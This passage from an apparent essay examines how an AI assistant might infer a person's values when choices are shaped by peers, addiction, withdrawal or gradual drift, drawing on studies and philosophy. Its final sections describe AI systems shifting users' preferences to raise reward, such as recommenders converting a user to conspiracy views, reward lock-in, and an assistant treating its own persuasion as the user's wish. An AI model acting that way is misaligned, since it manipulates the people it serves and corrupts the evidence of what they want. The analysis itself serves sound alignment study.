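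The difference in drinking appeared after the pair had separated, and this timing is what matters most for the baseline rule. An assistant would have been wrong to record those ten minutes as time alone and therefore free of influence. Participants also believed the other person was still drinking behind the divider, so they were out of sight but not socially alone. It is unknown how long the effect would last after the other person went home. The effect may also differ in people dependent on alcohol, whom the study excluded.

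### Three reasons to go to karaoke

Mara's perfect attendance at karaoke has at least three possible explanations, and the log would be the same under each. She may be bored and hiding it. She may have been bored at first, then come to want karaoke after years of teasing about being dull. Or she may have no interest in singing alone but value karaoke as something she and her colleagues do together.

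If Mara is hiding boredom, a secret ballot on whether to continue would reveal it, but she would vote yes in both of the other cases. Kuran's model takes private preferences as given, so it doesn't explain how pressure could create one. His later book, as quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a private preference as what a person would express without social pressures. This definition agrees with the ballot if Mara is hiding boredom. The two may disagree if years of teasing created her liking for karaoke, since she would vote for it in secret but might never have wanted it without the pressure.

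The explanations matter because they make different premises of the two rules fail.

| Why Mara goes | Majority rule | Baseline of private choices |
|---|---|---|
| She hides her boredom | M2 fails, because pressure determines what she does on most Fridays | B4 fails if she makes too few private choices about karaoke |
| She came to want it under pressure | M2 fails if the liking counts as a distortion | B1 fails, because nobody can identify a state free of the pressure without first deciding which of her wants are her own |
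| She values it because it is shared | M2 holds, because her colleagues are not distorting anything | B3 fails, because her choices alone have no authority over what she values in company, and B4 fails because she cannot make the relevant choice alone |

For the preference she adopted under pressure, the assistant could keep B1 by defining the baseline as "when she is alone", which is easy to check. But B2, the premise that the baseline is free of the influence, would then fail, because she still holds the adopted preference when she is alone.

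### Values that exist only in company

Relational accounts of autonomy support the third explanation. Philosophers such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, who edited the collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000), reject the idea that an autonomous person decides in isolation. People learn to reflect on what they want by talking and arguing with others, and many of the things they care about, such as friendship and loyalty, inherently involve other people. On this view, Mara's company is part of what she values, so removing it to find out what she really values would leave that part out.

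People also use company to live by values they already hold. Mara might join a running club because she knows she won't run alone. She wouldn't run on her evenings alone, and an assistant that took those evenings as the baseline would conclude that she doesn't value running. This is a strong objection to B3, because here her lapses happen when she is alone.

The argument does not justify trusting every kind of company. Relational theorists generally hold that some relationships support autonomy and others undermine it, so the assistant would need to know which kind Mara has. Her colleagues' reaction when she says no is useful evidence. Her attendance is poor evidence that she likes karaoke if they ignore her for a week after she misses a Friday, but much better evidence if nobody minds and she comes back anyway. The assistant can observe this without waiting for her to be alone, although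 a group can pressure someone without ever punishing her.

### Preferences adapted to constraint

The opposing worry is that people come to want whatever their circumstances allow. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls such preferences adaptive. His example is the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't notice or control the change in his preference, and Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. The economist Amartya Sen argues that people in lasting deprivation often stop desiring what they have no hope of getting, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well their lives are going.

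In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a brick kiln worker in India who accepted lower pay than men for heavier work because she assumed things would always be that way. Under the majority rule, she counts as content with her wage. A baseline of private choices might give the same result, since she would have no better job to choose even when alone. Nussbaum instead judges such lives by a list of capabilities that she thinks every society should secure for everyone, including bodily health and some control over one's surroundings. This avoids mistaking resignation for satisfaction, but the standard comes from the list rather than from Jayamma's own behavior.

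Critics answer that outsiders are too quick to call a preference adapted. The philosopher Uma Narayan argues that many women who follow restrictive customs understand the drawbacks and are making the best bargain available. Jayamma's silence is consistent with this view, because complaining might only have lost her the job. The worry about adaptation is strongest when someone has never had a real alternative, so it is much weaker for Mara, who could do something else on any Friday.

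Offering people an alternative can provide some evidence. In another experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and doing so in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Normally, 18 per cent chose the malls, but about 33 per cent did so among women who had first learned that 82 per cent of young married men supported women working outside the home. Preferences that had fully adapted to constraint would probably not have changed so quickly, so some of these women had most likely already wanted the outside job but feared disapproval. About two thirds of the informed women still chose to work from home. They may have preferred it for reasons of their own, doubted the figure, faced opposition at home, or adapted to a lifetime of restriction.

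### When a private choice is a usable baseline

Privacy protects a choice from social pressure only if the consequences stay private too. The Saudi husbands chose on their own phones, but the neighbours would eventually see whether their wives went out to work. Their anonymous opinions were therefore a better guide to their private preferences than their sign-ups, even though signing up required them to give something up. Similarly, Mara can decline an invitation by private message, but her colleagues will notice that she isn't there.

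This suggests using secrecy, rather than solitude, as the baseline. Suppose the office votes anonymously on what to do next Friday. Mara can then choose a group activity without her colleagues learning how she voted. If she has been hiding boredom with karaoke, she can safely vote against it, and if she values it because it is shared, she can vote to keep it. Her evenings alone don't offer these choices. Asking her privately would give similar evidence, provided her colleagues can't find out the answer and the assistant doesn't influence it.

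Even a weekly ballot would take most of a year to show reliably that Mara prefers to stay at home if her preference is as slight as that of the weak saver, who needed about 45 baseline choices. If she had come to like karaoke under pressure, a ballot wouldn't reveal that either. Prentice and Miller followed men whose attitudes to drinking moved towards a norm they had misperceived, and a secret vote after that shift would have recorded only the changed attitudes.

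## Addiction

Addiction affects what a person wants at the moment of choosing. A smoker still has her craving when she chooses in private, so she can't escape it with a secret ballot, as Mara can escape pressure from her colleagues. Taking the drug away can also make the craving stronger. This causes problems both for a rule that counts all episodes and for a rule that uses only the drug-free ones.

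### What a count makes of heavy and occasional use

*The Role of Behavioral Interventions in Buprenorphine Maintenance Treatment* describes a trial of buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin. Before treatment, the patients reported using opioids on an average of 5.3 days a week. An assistant that counted days would find opioid use on 76 per cent of them and conclude that the patients wanted opioids, although they had all signed up for treatment. If their drug use went against their sober values, then premise M2, that influenced episodes are a minority, was false for them.

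A count works much better for someone who drinks heavily one weekend a month and regrets it. The drinking affects two or three days in 30, so the other days are a large majority.

In many cases between these two, the result depends on what the assistant counts. Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day, at six minutes each, smokes every day but for only two of her 16 waking hours. She may want a cigarette for much of the other 14. A recovering alcoholic may want a drink every evening and refuse it each time. The assistant would infer that she values drinking if it counted her desires, but sobriety if it counted her actions. Somebody must first decide whether a resisted craving expresses a value or whether only the resistance does.

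### When the drug-free state is withdrawal

Days without heroin are the obvious baseline for a heroin user, but the first few may involve withdrawal, as they do for people who stop opioid maintenance. B1 holds because a urine test can identify days without heroin. If the baseline includes withdrawal, however, B2, the premise that the baseline is free of the influence, fails because the assistant chose the baseline by looking for abstinence.

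Giordano, Bickel and colleagues (2002), in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin*, measured how much this matters. They studied 13 people who were taking buprenorphine for opioid dependence. A fivefold dose prevents withdrawal for about four days, so by the fifth day the patients were mildly deprived. Each patient attended eight sessions on such days, making choices before the next dose in four of them and two hours after it in the other four. The choices were between a hypothetical reward now and a larger one later, and Giordano and colleagues fitted them to the formula

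V = A / (1 + k·D)

Here V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after a delay D. The larger k is, the faster a reward loses value with delay, and the reward has lost half its value when D equals 1/k.

The same six researchers also asked patients to price an extra dose of buprenorphine through real choices between the dose and cash. Jarrett (2007) reports in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* that the patients would receive the dose or the cash five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue.

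| | After a dose | Before a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Delay that halves the value of $1,000 | 62 weeks | 33 weeks |
| Delay that halves the value of a matching amount of heroin | 21 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Median price of an extra dose in five days | $35 | $60 |

By the formula, $1,000 in a year's time was worth about $540 to these patients after a dose and about $390 before one. An assistant choosing between the extra dose and $50 on a patient's behalf would take the cash if it trusted the patient's preferences after a dose, and the extra dose if it trusted their preferences before one. A rule based on abstinence would select the preferences from before a dose, because the patients had then gone five days without an opioid.

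The evidence comes from few people. Another 13 patients dropped out or failed the drug tests, so the results describe only those who stayed off other opioids. The pricing study also had 13 participants and lasted eight weeks, so it probably used the same patients and doesn't count as independent support.

Other research has mixed results. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (Downey, Haynes and colleagues, 2022) calculated effect sizes for 23 studies of people and animals deprived of drugs, food, sleep or other things. Opioid deprivation increased discounting by 0.42 to 1.72 standard deviations, a moderate to very large effect, but participants in those experiments only imagined being deprived. The effects of lost sleep ranged from −0.21 to 0.07. Downey and colleagues add that deprivation may change how much people want a reward without changing how much they discount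 delayed rewards. A learner given only the choices could easily mistake one change for the other.

### What people in each state fail to foresee

The patients in the pricing study were also predicting how badly they would want the dose when it arrived, and the craving patients seem to have predicted better. They offered $60 for a dose in five days' time, while patients who had just taken a dose offered $35. In a separate part of the study, craving patients valued an extra dose at $75 if they could have it at once, which is much closer to $60 than to $35.

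In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008), Michael Sayette and colleagues assigned 98 smokers to three groups. One group predicted, while craving, how much money they would want for waiting another five minutes to smoke during a later craving session. Another made the same prediction while not craving, and a third attended only a craving session, for comparison. To produce the craving, the researchers had smokers go 12 hours without a cigarette and then hold a lit one, according to Cancer Research UK's *Nicotine cravings hit harder than people imagine* (2008). The University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting?* reports that in the later session, nearly half of those who had predicted without craving wanted more money than they had predicted, compared with a quarter of those who had predicted while craving.

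These results weaken the case for trusting calm people about everything. A smoker who isn't craving may be the better judge of whether she wants to be a smoker, but she underestimates how hard quitting will be. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* cites evidence of the opposite error, that craving smokers overestimate how much they will want cigarettes in the future. An assistant could reasonably use a smoker's craving state to predict her next craving, but use neither state alone to predict how she will feel in a month.

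### How craving changes learning and choice

To correct for craving instead of discarding the choices it affects, an assistant would need to know in which direction craving shifts those choices. Kulkarni, Berner and colleagues (2023), in *A generalizable computational mechanism underlying the interaction between momentary craving and decision-making*, found that the direction depends on the drug. They had 132 drinkers and cannabis users choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out more often. The reward was a picture of a coin in some rounds and a picture of alcohol or cannabis in others, and participants rated their craving as they played.

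People learn in such tasks by comparing each reward with what they expected, and the learning rate is how far each surprise shifts their expectations. When the rewards were coins, craving made them seem larger to both drinkers and cannabis users. When the rewards were drug pictures, craving raised the learning rate of drinkers and lowered that of cannabis users, so a correction that worked for drinkers would make the estimate worse for cannabis users. The effect would also be hard to spot by counting correct choices, since both groups picked the better machine about 70 per cent of the time with either kind of reward. In drinkers, craving also rose after outcomes that were better than expected, so it was partly a result of the choices that an observer would want to correct.

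Changing how people feel about alcohol may also affect their choices indirectly. *Value-based decision-making in regular alcohol consumers following experimental manipulation of alcohol value* (Copeland, Stafford and Field, 2024) reports an experiment in which 36 regular drinkers watched one video that made drinking look fun and another that made it look unpleasant. After each video, they chose quickly between pairs of alcoholic drinks and between pairs of soft drinks. The researchers used the speed and accuracy of these choices to estimate how quickly evidence of a drink's value built up in each participant's mind.

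| | After the positive video | After the negative video |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks | 1.89 | 1.88 |
| Soft drinks | 1.89 | 2.02 |

The unpleasant video left the figure for alcohol almost unchanged but raised the figure for soft drinks. After that video, the soft drink figure differed by 0.31 standard deviations from the alcohol figure, and by 0.38 from the soft drink figure after the positive video. Both effects are fairly small. A stricter follow-up test did not confirm the second difference, and the study had no neutral video. But if the result holds up, someone who switches from beer to juice may like beer as much as ever, and a log of her drinks would show only that she now chooses juice over beer.

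Heavy drinkers also still weigh alcohol against other things. In *Choice of alcohol over a natural reward*, people chose between alcohol and snacks that carried varying numbers of points. Heavy drinkers had no preference when the points were about equal, while light drinkers needed roughly one extra point to choose alcohol. Both groups chose alcohol more often when it carried more points. This counts against treating every drink a heavy drinker takes as a reflex unrelated to what they want.

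### Three readings of one log

Suppose a log covers 100 days for Ray, who uses heroin. On 75 days he walks home from work past the flat where he can buy it, and on 70 of those days he buys and uses it. On the other 25 days he pays £2 for a bus that takes just as long but goes another way, and he doesn't use. Under the majority rule, a learner would conclude that he wants heroin. Economists and computer scientists have proposed three models of choice that would lead the learner to different conclusions.

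Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) treats addiction as the result of planning ahead. In a simple version of the model, a person chooses how much of the drug to take in each period, cₜ, to maximise the sum over time of

ρᵗ · u(cₜ, Sₜ, yₜ)

Here yₜ is everything else the person consumes, and ρ, a number below 1, gives less weight to later periods. Sₜ is a stock of past use that grows with each dose and fades over time. A larger stock can make life worse overall while making the next dose more valuable, which is how the person becomes addicted. But they foresee all of this, so their use reveals that the drug is worth its price and the later harm to them. *Value signals guiding choices for cannabis versus non-drug rewards* describes economists' more general assumption that someone who chooses a bag of cannabis over $10 must value the cannabis more, at least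 in those precise circumstances.

The model correctly predicts that smokers cut down when they expect cigarettes to become more expensive. However, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi pointed out in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001) that smokers who plan ahead but lack self-control would do the same. The two models fit similar behaviour but imply different taxes, because only smokers who lack self-control would benefit from a tax that helps them smoke less.

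A model that treats drug use as a deliberate choice can still allow for mistaken beliefs. Greenwood, Guner and Kopecky (2025) model Americans as weighing the odds of addiction and death when they choose whether to use opioids. They find that misinformation about the risk of addiction was an important cause of the opioid epidemic between 2000 and 2010. If someone started taking opioids because a doctor said they were safe, that choice does not show that they were willing to become addicted.

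Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction has trouble explaining why Ray spends £2 on the bus to avoid the flat. Under the theory, if he doesn't want heroin on a given day, he can walk past without buying any, so he has no reason to pay for the bus.

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), Bernheim and Rangel model a person as being in either a cold mode or a hot mode. In the cold mode, the person chooses sensibly and knows their own weakness. A cue, such as the sight of a dealer's flat, may trigger the hot mode, in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences. Past use makes this more likely. A system that uses this model to infer a person's values discards choices made in the hot mode and learns from the steps the person takes in the cold mode to avoid cues or seek treatment. There is some evidence that places have such effects. Downey and colleagues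 cite an experiment in which 20 problem gamblers were less patient about money in a betting venue than in settings such as a coffee shop.

The learner must identify the hot mode by the cue, because labelling every day of heroin use as hot would assume the conclusion. If it discards everything Ray does outside the flat, including the five days when he walked past without buying, the only evidence left is his choice of route home. He chose the risky route, walking, three times out of four. The model assumes he knew that walking carried a 93 per cent chance of using, so on those 75 days avoiding heroin was worth no more than about £2.14 to him. The cue-triggered model therefore doesn't automatically show that a heavy user wants to stop.

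The third model explains the walks differently. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built a learner that allows for present bias, an excessive pull towards immediate rewards. It uses the same discounting formula as Giordano and colleagues. Suppose using heroin gives Ray 10 units of pleasure at once and 18 units of harm the next day, and k is 1 per day. Outside the flat, the harm feels like 18/2, or 9, less than the pleasure of 10, so he buys. A day earlier, the pleasure feels like 10/2, or 5, and the harm like 18/3, or 6, so he plans not to.

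His next choice depends on whether he foresees the reversal. A naive person expects to stick to the plan, walks home and gives in, while a sophisticated person expects to give in and so takes the bus. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with someone heading for a vegetarian café who either passes a doughnut shop and succumbs or takes a longer route to avoid it. Their learner can infer from either route that the person prefers the café on reflection. People shown such routes also explained the choices by temptation and false beliefs.

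| Model | The 70 days of use | The walks and bus rides | What Ray wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Heroin was worth its full cost | The bus needs some other explanation | Heroin, on most days |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | Not evidence of his values | He knew the risk and usually took it | To avoid heroin, but seldom enough to pay £2 |
| Present bias | A reward close at hand outweighed a larger cost | He sometimes expected to resist and sometimes expected to give in | To avoid heroin, when he considers it from a distance |

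The present-bias reading probably fits Ray best, because it explains both the walks and the bus rides. But the agents in Evans and colleagues' model are either always naive or always sophisticated, and Ray seems to be both. The model also needs a value for k, which may change with his last dose. If treatment reduced his k by the same proportion as it reduced k for money in Giordano and colleagues' patients, his k would fall to about 0.53. The cost would then feel like 11.8 when he was outside the flat, and he would walk past. A learner that assumed a constant k would have to infer from this that he had stopped liking heroin.

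All three models also contain a normative assumption. Evans and colleagues' learner takes a person's values from the distant view, in which neither the pleasure nor the cost is close. One could object that this view is the distorted one, because Ray can't feel from a distance how much he needs the drug, just as the smokers couldn't when they weren't craving. Becker and Murphy avoid ranking the near and distant views by assuming that they never conflict, much as the AI in the heroin model assumed that people are rational.

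### Willing and unwilling addicts

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the classic reason to doubt that an addict's values can be inferred from drug use alone. Frankfurt imagined two people with the same physical addiction who both always end up taking the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. The willing addict is happy with his desire for the drug and would try to restore it if it began to fade. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a desire about which desire should move one to act. He also describes a third addict, the wanton, who has no second-order volitions.

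Frankfurt's unwilling, willing and wanton addicts would all have the same record of heroin use. By his standard, using heroin conflicts with the unwilling addict's values and agrees with the willing addict's. If neither has any drug-free days, we can't distinguish them by what they do in most episodes or by a drug-free baseline. We could distinguish them by offering a pill that removes the desire for heroin, because the unwilling addict would take it and the willing addict would refuse it. Real treatment is a less clear test because it takes time and causes discomfort, and because people also enter it to please a partner or a court.

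Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order volitions are just more desires, and that Frankfurt had not shown why they should represent what the person really values. This matters in practice because such volitions may change with the dose, much as Tess's view of herself changed with her treatment. A smoker may disown her desire for cigarettes after breakfast and defend it at midnight when she has run out.

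### Consent to prescribed heroin

Doctors in several countries have prescribed heroin to people who depend on it and for whom other treatments had failed. Louis Charland argued in *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002) that people dependent on heroin may not be mentally competent to consent to trials that supply it. He thought that a competent person must both understand the facts and be accountable for the values behind the decision, and that addiction may have shaped those values around heroin.

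Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006) that a desire for drugs is a strong but ordinary appetite, like hunger, and would undermine consent only if it were irresistible. They denied that the desire for heroin is irresistible, and argued that people who approach researchers are likely to be sober and able to think clearly. Tom Walker, in *Giving Addicts Their Drug of Choice* (2008), objected that both sides put too much weight on whether the desire is irresistible, since a man dying of thirst can't resist water but still has good reason to accept it.

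Foddy and Savulescu are right that a strong desire doesn't by itself make someone incompetent. Their point about sobriety is weaker, because a person who isn't intoxicated may be in withdrawal, and the buprenorphine patients priced the same dose very differently depending on when researchers asked. A clinic could ask each patient both shortly after a dose and shortly before the next. If the patient agreed both times, the answer would at least not depend on which of those times the clinic chose, and it would be closer to what Bernheim and Rangel call an unambiguous choice.

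Even if a patient's consent is valid, an assistant could infer little from it about what she values. One patient may accept prescribed heroin because she likes heroin, and another because the clinic's supply is clean and she hopes to stop within a year. Both would sign the same consent form, though Charland's worry applies mainly to the first patient.

### Stable maintenance treatment

Patients on methadone or buprenorphine take an opioid, often daily, so they are not abstinent. But a steady dose does not intoxicate them the way heroin does. The Recovery Research Institute's *Does reduced craving explain why opioid use disorder medications are helpful?* describes how these medicines ease both withdrawal and craving, although many patients continue to use illicit opioids.

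In the buprenorphine trial, reported opioid use fell to 0.4 days a week during treatment. An assistant that counted only illicit use would find opioid use on 6 per cent of days instead of 76, and would soon conclude that the patients wanted to avoid opioids. If it counted buprenorphine as the influence, it would treat almost every day of treatment as influenced. The patients may also have used opioids more often than they reported, since only 40 to 44 per cent of urine tests were free of opioids.

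The hours after a maintenance dose are probably the best available baseline for these patients. B1 holds because the clinic's records show when those hours are. B4 holds too, because patients can work, shop and see friends then, and so make most of the choices an assistant needs to observe. B2 holds if the influence is craving or withdrawal, but not if it is opioids of any kind.

B5, the premise that the state stays the same, is less certain. *Trajectories of impulsivity in opioid use disorder treatment* found that patients' discount rates changed during treatment and peaked around the times when they used illicit drugs, whereas the rates of people without the disorder were stable. Patients also discounted more steeply than the comparison group, though the difference was smaller than earlier studies had suggested. One of these, *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards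 than non-drug-using controls* (1999), found that 56 heroin users discounted money at twice the rate of 60 people who did not use drugs. An assistant that learned a patient's values in her first month of treatment might therefore find that her discount rate had risen or fallen by the sixth month.

She may also want to leave the state that the assistant treats as her baseline. Suppose she says, two hours after a dose, that she wants to be off buprenorphine by the summer. The assistant should take this seriously as evidence of what she wants. But it should ask again before her next dose, when she will have a better idea of how hard it would be to go without one.

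## How slow drift carries the baseline with it

A patient on buprenorphine can name the month her treatment began, so an assistant knows when to start looking for changes in what she wants. Many changes have no such date. Suppose an app makes Mara very slightly keener each day to go out, whether or not she drinks wine or has company. After two years she may want the opposite of what she wanted at the start, although no evening differed much from the one before.

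### A gap that never grows

Suppose Mara's preference for saving, measured in log-odds as before, has long been steady at +1, so that she saves on 73 per cent of evenings. From day 0 it falls by 0.002 a day. To allow for people changing, her assistant uses a rolling baseline, the average of her preference over the previous 90 days. An alarm sounds if today's preference differs from that baseline by more than 0.3.

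The previous 90 days lie 45.5 days back on average. Once the drift has lasted 90 days, the gap is therefore 0.002 × 45.5, or about 0.09. For a drift of r per day and a window of w days,

gap = r · (w + 1) / 2

The time since the drift began does not appear in the formula, so the gap stays the same for as long as the drift continues.

| Day | Preference | Evenings of saving | Rolling baseline | Gap |
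|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | 73% | +1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | +0.80 | 69% | +0.89 | 0.09 |
| 300 | +0.40 | 60% | +0.49 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0 | 50% | +0.09 | 0.09 |
| 730 | −0.46 | 39% | −0.37 | 0.09 |

The alarm would sound only if Mara drifted more than three times as fast. A 300-day window would barely catch this drift, on day 284, and would miss a slightly slower one. A frozen baseline, fixed at +1 on day 0, would catch Mara's drift after 150 days, when the gap passes 0.3.

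The majority rule does react to the drift, but late. After two years Mara will have saved on about 412 of 730 evenings, so saving will still be the majority choice in the whole log, although she has preferred going out since day 500. The two choices become equal on about day 1,000, and going out is the majority choice from then on. If the app has distorted her values, the rule is right until about day 1,000 and wrong afterwards. If she has sincerely changed her mind, it is wrong from day 500 to about day 1,000.

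Discounting unusual evenings does not help, because Mara's chance of saving never falls by more than a twentieth of a percentage point from one day to the next. M2 also requires the influenced evenings to be a minority that can be set aside, but every evening after the first is influenced a little. The baseline rule fails at B5, the premise that the state does not change. A breath test can still identify an evening without wine on day 730, but Mara's choices on such an evening no longer express the same values as on day 0.

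### Shifting baselines

*Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (Pauly, 1995) described a similar pattern among fisheries scientists. Each generation took the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measured decline from there, so it left out earlier losses. Fishers do the same. In the Gulf of California, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs, yet few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common.

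Pauly wanted scientists to use old anecdotes about catches, and an assistant could likewise consult a budget or diary that Mara wrote before the drift began. Old catch records show how many fish there were, and most people agree that losing them was bad, but Mara's budget would show what she wanted without settling whether she was right to want it.

Her preferences might also have drifted without the app. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that what people want changes with age, circumstances and their own actions. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak beforehand. Mara's first few nights out could therefore make later ones more attractive even if nobody encouraged her. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern AI systems' influence on how preferences develop, instead of treating preferences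 as a fixed target.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) identifies two ways in which current methods treat values as fixed. Some methods adopt one set of values as a permanent target, which is a frozen baseline. Personalised assistants target the user's current inferred preferences, which become a rolling baseline if the assistant keeps updating its estimate.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

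Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal model for comparing such choices. The standard model of a decision problem, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a rule for how situations change, and one reward function. Their version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ covers anything in the person that affects how they judge events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The model uses

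T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R_θ(s, a, s′)

T is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′. R_θ is the reward that a person in state θ assigns to that step. Each R_θ is defined for every step, including steps that take place while the person is in another state, so a person can have a view now about how a system should treat them after they have changed.

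A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total reward under R_θ. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives 10 points to each day without videos and −100 to each day with them. Converted Bob gives −100 to a day without videos and 100 to a day with them. Over three days, the better policy depends on whose scores count:

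| Whose scores count | No videos | Videos every day | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day (current) | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Videos |
| Bob's at the start (initial) | 30 | −300 | No videos |
| Bob's at the end (final) | 30 | 300 | Videos |
| Bob's as he would have been without the system (natural) | 30 | −300 | No videos |
| Those of one chosen Bob (privileged) | 30 or −300 | −300 or 300 | Depends on the choice |

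### What goes wrong with each choice

Using current scores is like using a rolling baseline that updates at once. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use current scores when their reward is the user's engagement at each moment. Converting Bob doesn't raise the total score over one or two days, but it does from the third day. For a simple case with two reward functions and an irreversible change, they prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change whenever the person's average score afterwards is higher than any attainable without it. Even a small gain is therefore enough. If Mara lost 100 points of satisfaction while being changed, but her satisfaction was half a point higher every day after that, the gain would make up for the loss after 200 days.

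We can conclude from the scores that Bob gains more than he loses only if natural Bob and converted Bob score on the same scale. Natural Bob could demand a larger penalty to prevent his conversion, converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable remedy either, because a system that does so will choose clickbait, which gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later.

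Final scores give a system even more freedom, because they ignore the person's earlier objections. The system gains from converting Bob after a single day. The argument for final scores is that people often judge best in hindsight, as when a student comes to appreciate a hard course, but this holds only if the system hasn't shaped that hindsight. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

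If the system scores outcomes by Bob's initial preferences, it leaves him alone when he starts out in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to show him conspiracy videos forever. If he lost interest by chance, it would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month may not solve this, because a converted Bob will ask for more videos each time. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy thought patterns, and then encourages those patterns after he would have begun to question them.

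A frozen baseline can also push a person away from the state it came from. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that follows his initial scores will encourage him until he becomes one. He will then dislike being a poet, and the system will keep him in that life because he used to want it.

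Natural scores change the standard in the way the person would have changed without the system. This would free Charlie if he was going to question his habits anyway. It doesn't help Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the system still pushes him into poetry. It also gives the system no credit for improvements the person would never have reached alone, which may be why someone hires a tutor or a therapist. A stricter version forbids any departure from the natural course of the person's reward functions. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy it permits is to do nothing.

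Privileged scores come from one cognitive state that somebody has selected as correct. The state can be imaginary, such as that of an ideal observer who knows everything and judges calmly. The baseline rule is a modest version of the same idea, in which B3, the premise that the baseline has authority, selects the state. This objective may work well if the right state is selected, but nothing in the model helps anyone select it.

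### The same numbers for a conspiracy and a workout

Carroll and colleagues argue that even a better formula would not identify the distorted state. They give an example with the same scores as Bob's, in which actions change the person's state in the same way, but the story is different. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even on future occasions when she is tired.

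Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would want the video system to leave Bob alone. A formula that receives only the scores and the transitions must treat the two cases alike, so by that standard it will get at least one wrong.

One could object that the model leaves out what distinguishes the cases. For example, Bob's new state rests on false beliefs, while Diana's need not. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but doubt that anyone could elicit every morally relevant fact in practice. Including some of these facts would still reduce the problem, since false beliefs are sometimes easy to check. Mara's drift is harder, because she may know exactly what she loses by spending her evenings as she does and mind less than she used to.

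### When a system learns from behaviour it has shaped

The app may be causing Mara's drift without anyone planning it. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes how platforms treat clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people prefer. The platform's output influences what people click and watch, and that behavior becomes its next training data.

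*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes several loops of this kind, two of which matter here. In one, users can respond only to what the system recommends, so an app that never suggests a quiet evening collects no evidence that Mara would enjoy one. In the other, the suggestions change users' preferences.

A simple model of the second loop appears in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), where a user's new opinion is a weighted average of the old opinion and the recommended content. Suppose the app estimates Mara's preference p perfectly and recommends evenings suited to someone slightly more outgoing, at p − 0.1. If each day's recommendation has a weight of 2 per cent, then

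new p = 0.98 · p + 0.02 · (p − 0.1) = p − 0.002

This is the drift in the table. The app's model of Mara is always accurate, so testing how well it predicts her choices would never reveal a problem. As she becomes more outgoing, each retraining updates the model and its recommendations to match. More accurate data would not expose the problem either. In another simulation from the same work, new information about users' interests removed the system's measurement error over 50,000 steps. Such information can correct a misreading of someone's interests, but it cannot show whether the system helped create those interests.

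Choosing something repeatedly is therefore weak evidence of an independent preference. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about media and extends it to chatbots, where a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. It adds that this feedback does not always escalate, because other experiences can weaken it. In Mara's case, it might weaken if her friends tired of going out or her rent rose.

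The loop can also occur within a single conversation. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who repeatedly tells an assistant that they are too tired to write a report. The assistant has already inferred that the user cares about keeping their job, so it takes each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report. When the user finally gives in, this appears to confirm the assistant's inference. Yao offers no data on how often this happens, but the example shows how an assistant could count the result of its own persuasion as the user's preference.

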